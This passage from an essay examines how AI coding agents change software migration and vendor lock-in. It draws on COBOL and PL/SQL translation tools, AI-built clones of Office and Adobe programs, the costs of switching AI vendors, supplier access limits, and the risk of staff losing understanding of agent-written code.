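A company also doesn't have to hand the whole process to an agent. In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026), a fixed sequence of steps produced translations about as correct as those produced when the model chose the next step, and the fixed sequence's worst results were better.

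AI migration tools now also target Oracle's PL/SQL, the language that made its databases so hard to leave. *LegacyTranslate* (2026) uses one agent to draft a Java version and others to fit the draft to a company's own libraries and APIs. Most benchmarks test one function at a time and omit this fitting, so a high score is little help in predicting how long a real migration would take.

### The Office and Adobe clones

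In October 2026 Brandon Thomas, a developer whose company ArtCraft sells AI image and video tools, released free imitations of seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, Premiere and Acrobat. He built them with Claude Opus 5.5, partly because Adobe's cancellation fees annoyed him, according to TechSpot's *Software is over*. The Photoshop imitation took two weeks (PHLEARN, *ArtCraft*, 2026). Imitations of Word, Excel and PowerPoint followed within days.

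The Office clones largely work. Testers for Office Watch's *Free Microsoft Office Clones* (2026) opened and edited their own Microsoft 365 files without trouble, apart from some Excel functions, and called the interface "spookily familiar". The developers rate the Word clone about 60% ready for real work, and TechSpot's *The developer who cloned Photoshop using AI* gives their figures for PowerPoint and Excel as about 55% and 50%. The developers say the Excel clone is weak on very large workbooks and on accuracy with real-world files, both of which would matter to a finance department. The Adobe clones are also at an early stage and, according to Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones*, not ready to replace the originals.

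Thomas first promised to match Adobe's programs completely within a month, then said it would take months. Even if that is optimistic, the missing features are probably the easiest part to supply. A company that pays for Microsoft 365 also gets hosted email, Teams, file storage, security fixes, support when a file won't open, and the Entra ID accounts that its other programs use. ArtCraft says income from its AI tools will help pay for maintenance, but that gives little assurance to a company that expects to need its contract files in 2040.

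There is legal risk too. The developers say they worked from published file formats and by watching how Office behaves, without copying Microsoft's code. The old ruling that copyright did not protect the Lotus menu commands should help them, but that case did not involve AI, and an AI model may have been trained on the original code. That worry is greater when the original is open source. Techdirt's *Can Agentic AI Coding Tools Finally End Copyright For Software* discusses the dispute that followed an AI rewrite of chardet, a free program that detects a text file's character encoding.

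LibreOffice has been free for years and most companies still pay Microsoft, so being free does little to set another suite apart. The familiar interface may matter more. Learning is the largest cost in the 1,000-seat example, and it would fall from $200,000 to $50,000 if staff needed one hour to adjust instead of four. That $150,000 is more than the agents saved on data and integrations combined.

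A developer at the database company RavenDB is more sceptical in *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects*. RavenDB uses models to help maintain versions of its client software in several languages, and finds them very good at it. But the developer compares this work to what automatic code converters already did, and doubts that models let anyone simply take over a whole project. The clones are some evidence against that doubt, since nobody had Microsoft's code to translate, but it is unclear whether they will still be keeping up with Office in three years.

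### The same agents can replace an AI vendor

Prompts are text and connectors are mostly short programs, so an agent is well suited to rewriting them. *From Translation to Superset* (2026) describes a working AI agent whose developers moved its software from the language Rust to Python, adding 109,427 lines in three days. The agent did not change vendor, and a line count doesn't measure code quality, but rewriting a harness evidently no longer takes a year.

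In the customer-service example, if agents halved the hours spent on prompt repairs, connectors and permissions, the cost of moving to a rival would fall by about a fifth, from $140,000 to $110,000. The office software showed a similar drop. Most of the remaining cost is for testing. If the company moved when its current model was being retired, and agents did half of those same tasks whether it moved or stayed, moving would cost only $36,500 more than staying. A rival could easily cover that, or have its own agent do the work for free.

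AI agents can also raise switching costs by making it cheaper to build things that later have to be moved. If agents halve the cost of rebuilding a connector but the company builds three times as many, rebuilding them all to switch vendors costs 50% more than before. That could happen at a company that lets every department make its own agents.

Suppliers can also make things harder for the agent. These restrictions vary a good deal in how much they matter:

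- **Data that never leaves.** An agent can help to issue new passwords or train a new model, but it can't export the old passwords from Entra ID or the fine-tuned copy of a closed model.
- **Slow access.** In May 2025 Slack limited new commercial apps outside its own marketplace to one request a minute for message history, with at most 15 messages each. Copying a million messages at that rate would take 46 days. Apps that a customer built for its own use were exempt, so a company's own agent could still do it quickly, while a rival with a ready-made migration product could not.
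- **Paid access.** A supplier can charge for the access an agent needs, as Microsoft does with Copilot's Work IQ.
- **Contract terms.** OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. That could get in the way of a company that wants to train a replacement on its old agent's work, depending on how broadly a court read the word "competing".

None of these stops a company from taking its prompts and connectors elsewhere if it keeps them in its own systems. The agent's memory can be harder to move, because a vendor that hosts it can decide how quickly and in what format to export it. European customers can demand their data under the Data Act. An agent could also operate the old product's screens as a person would and copy one record at a time, but that is slow and the supplier's terms may forbid it.

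### When nobody remembers how the system works

Companies may also become more dependent on the agents themselves. If an agent writes, fixes and moves the connectors, the staff never learn how they work, and eventually nobody can take over the work or tell whether the agent has made a mistake.

Even without AI, a company can run short of developers who understand its software. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025), a paper on IBM's translation tool, says old COBOL systems are getting harder to maintain because fewer and fewer developers know the language. Agents could bring a company to the same point much sooner. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, reports that AI generates 75% of Google's new code, which engineers then approve. At the payments company Stripe, agents produce more than 1,300 accepted changes a week that contain no human-written code.

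Those figures show how much code people no longer write, but not how much they no longer understand. The best direct evidence on understanding is a randomised trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, which Anthropic published in January 2026. In the trial, 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those who worked by hand scored 67%. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) cites an earlier study in which programmers with AI tools ran their code less often, possibly because they trusted it too much. Neither study followed a company for years, and nobody appears to have measured how much lost knowledge adds to the cost of changing supplier.

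The loss also doesn't tie a company to a particular vendor. If Claude wrote the connectors and the code is in the company's own repository, GPT or an open-weight model can read and explain it. The company then needs a capable agent, which several firms sell. It depends on Anthropic only if the reasons behind the code are stored in a memory that Anthropic hosts.

Checking a migration is harder to automate than translating the software. A rival vendor's AI agent can translate a payroll system over a weekend, but someone at the company has to know that the old system correctly gives night staff an extra hour's pay when the clocks go back. If that person has left and nobody wrote the rule down, the company may not notice that the new system omits it until the end of October.
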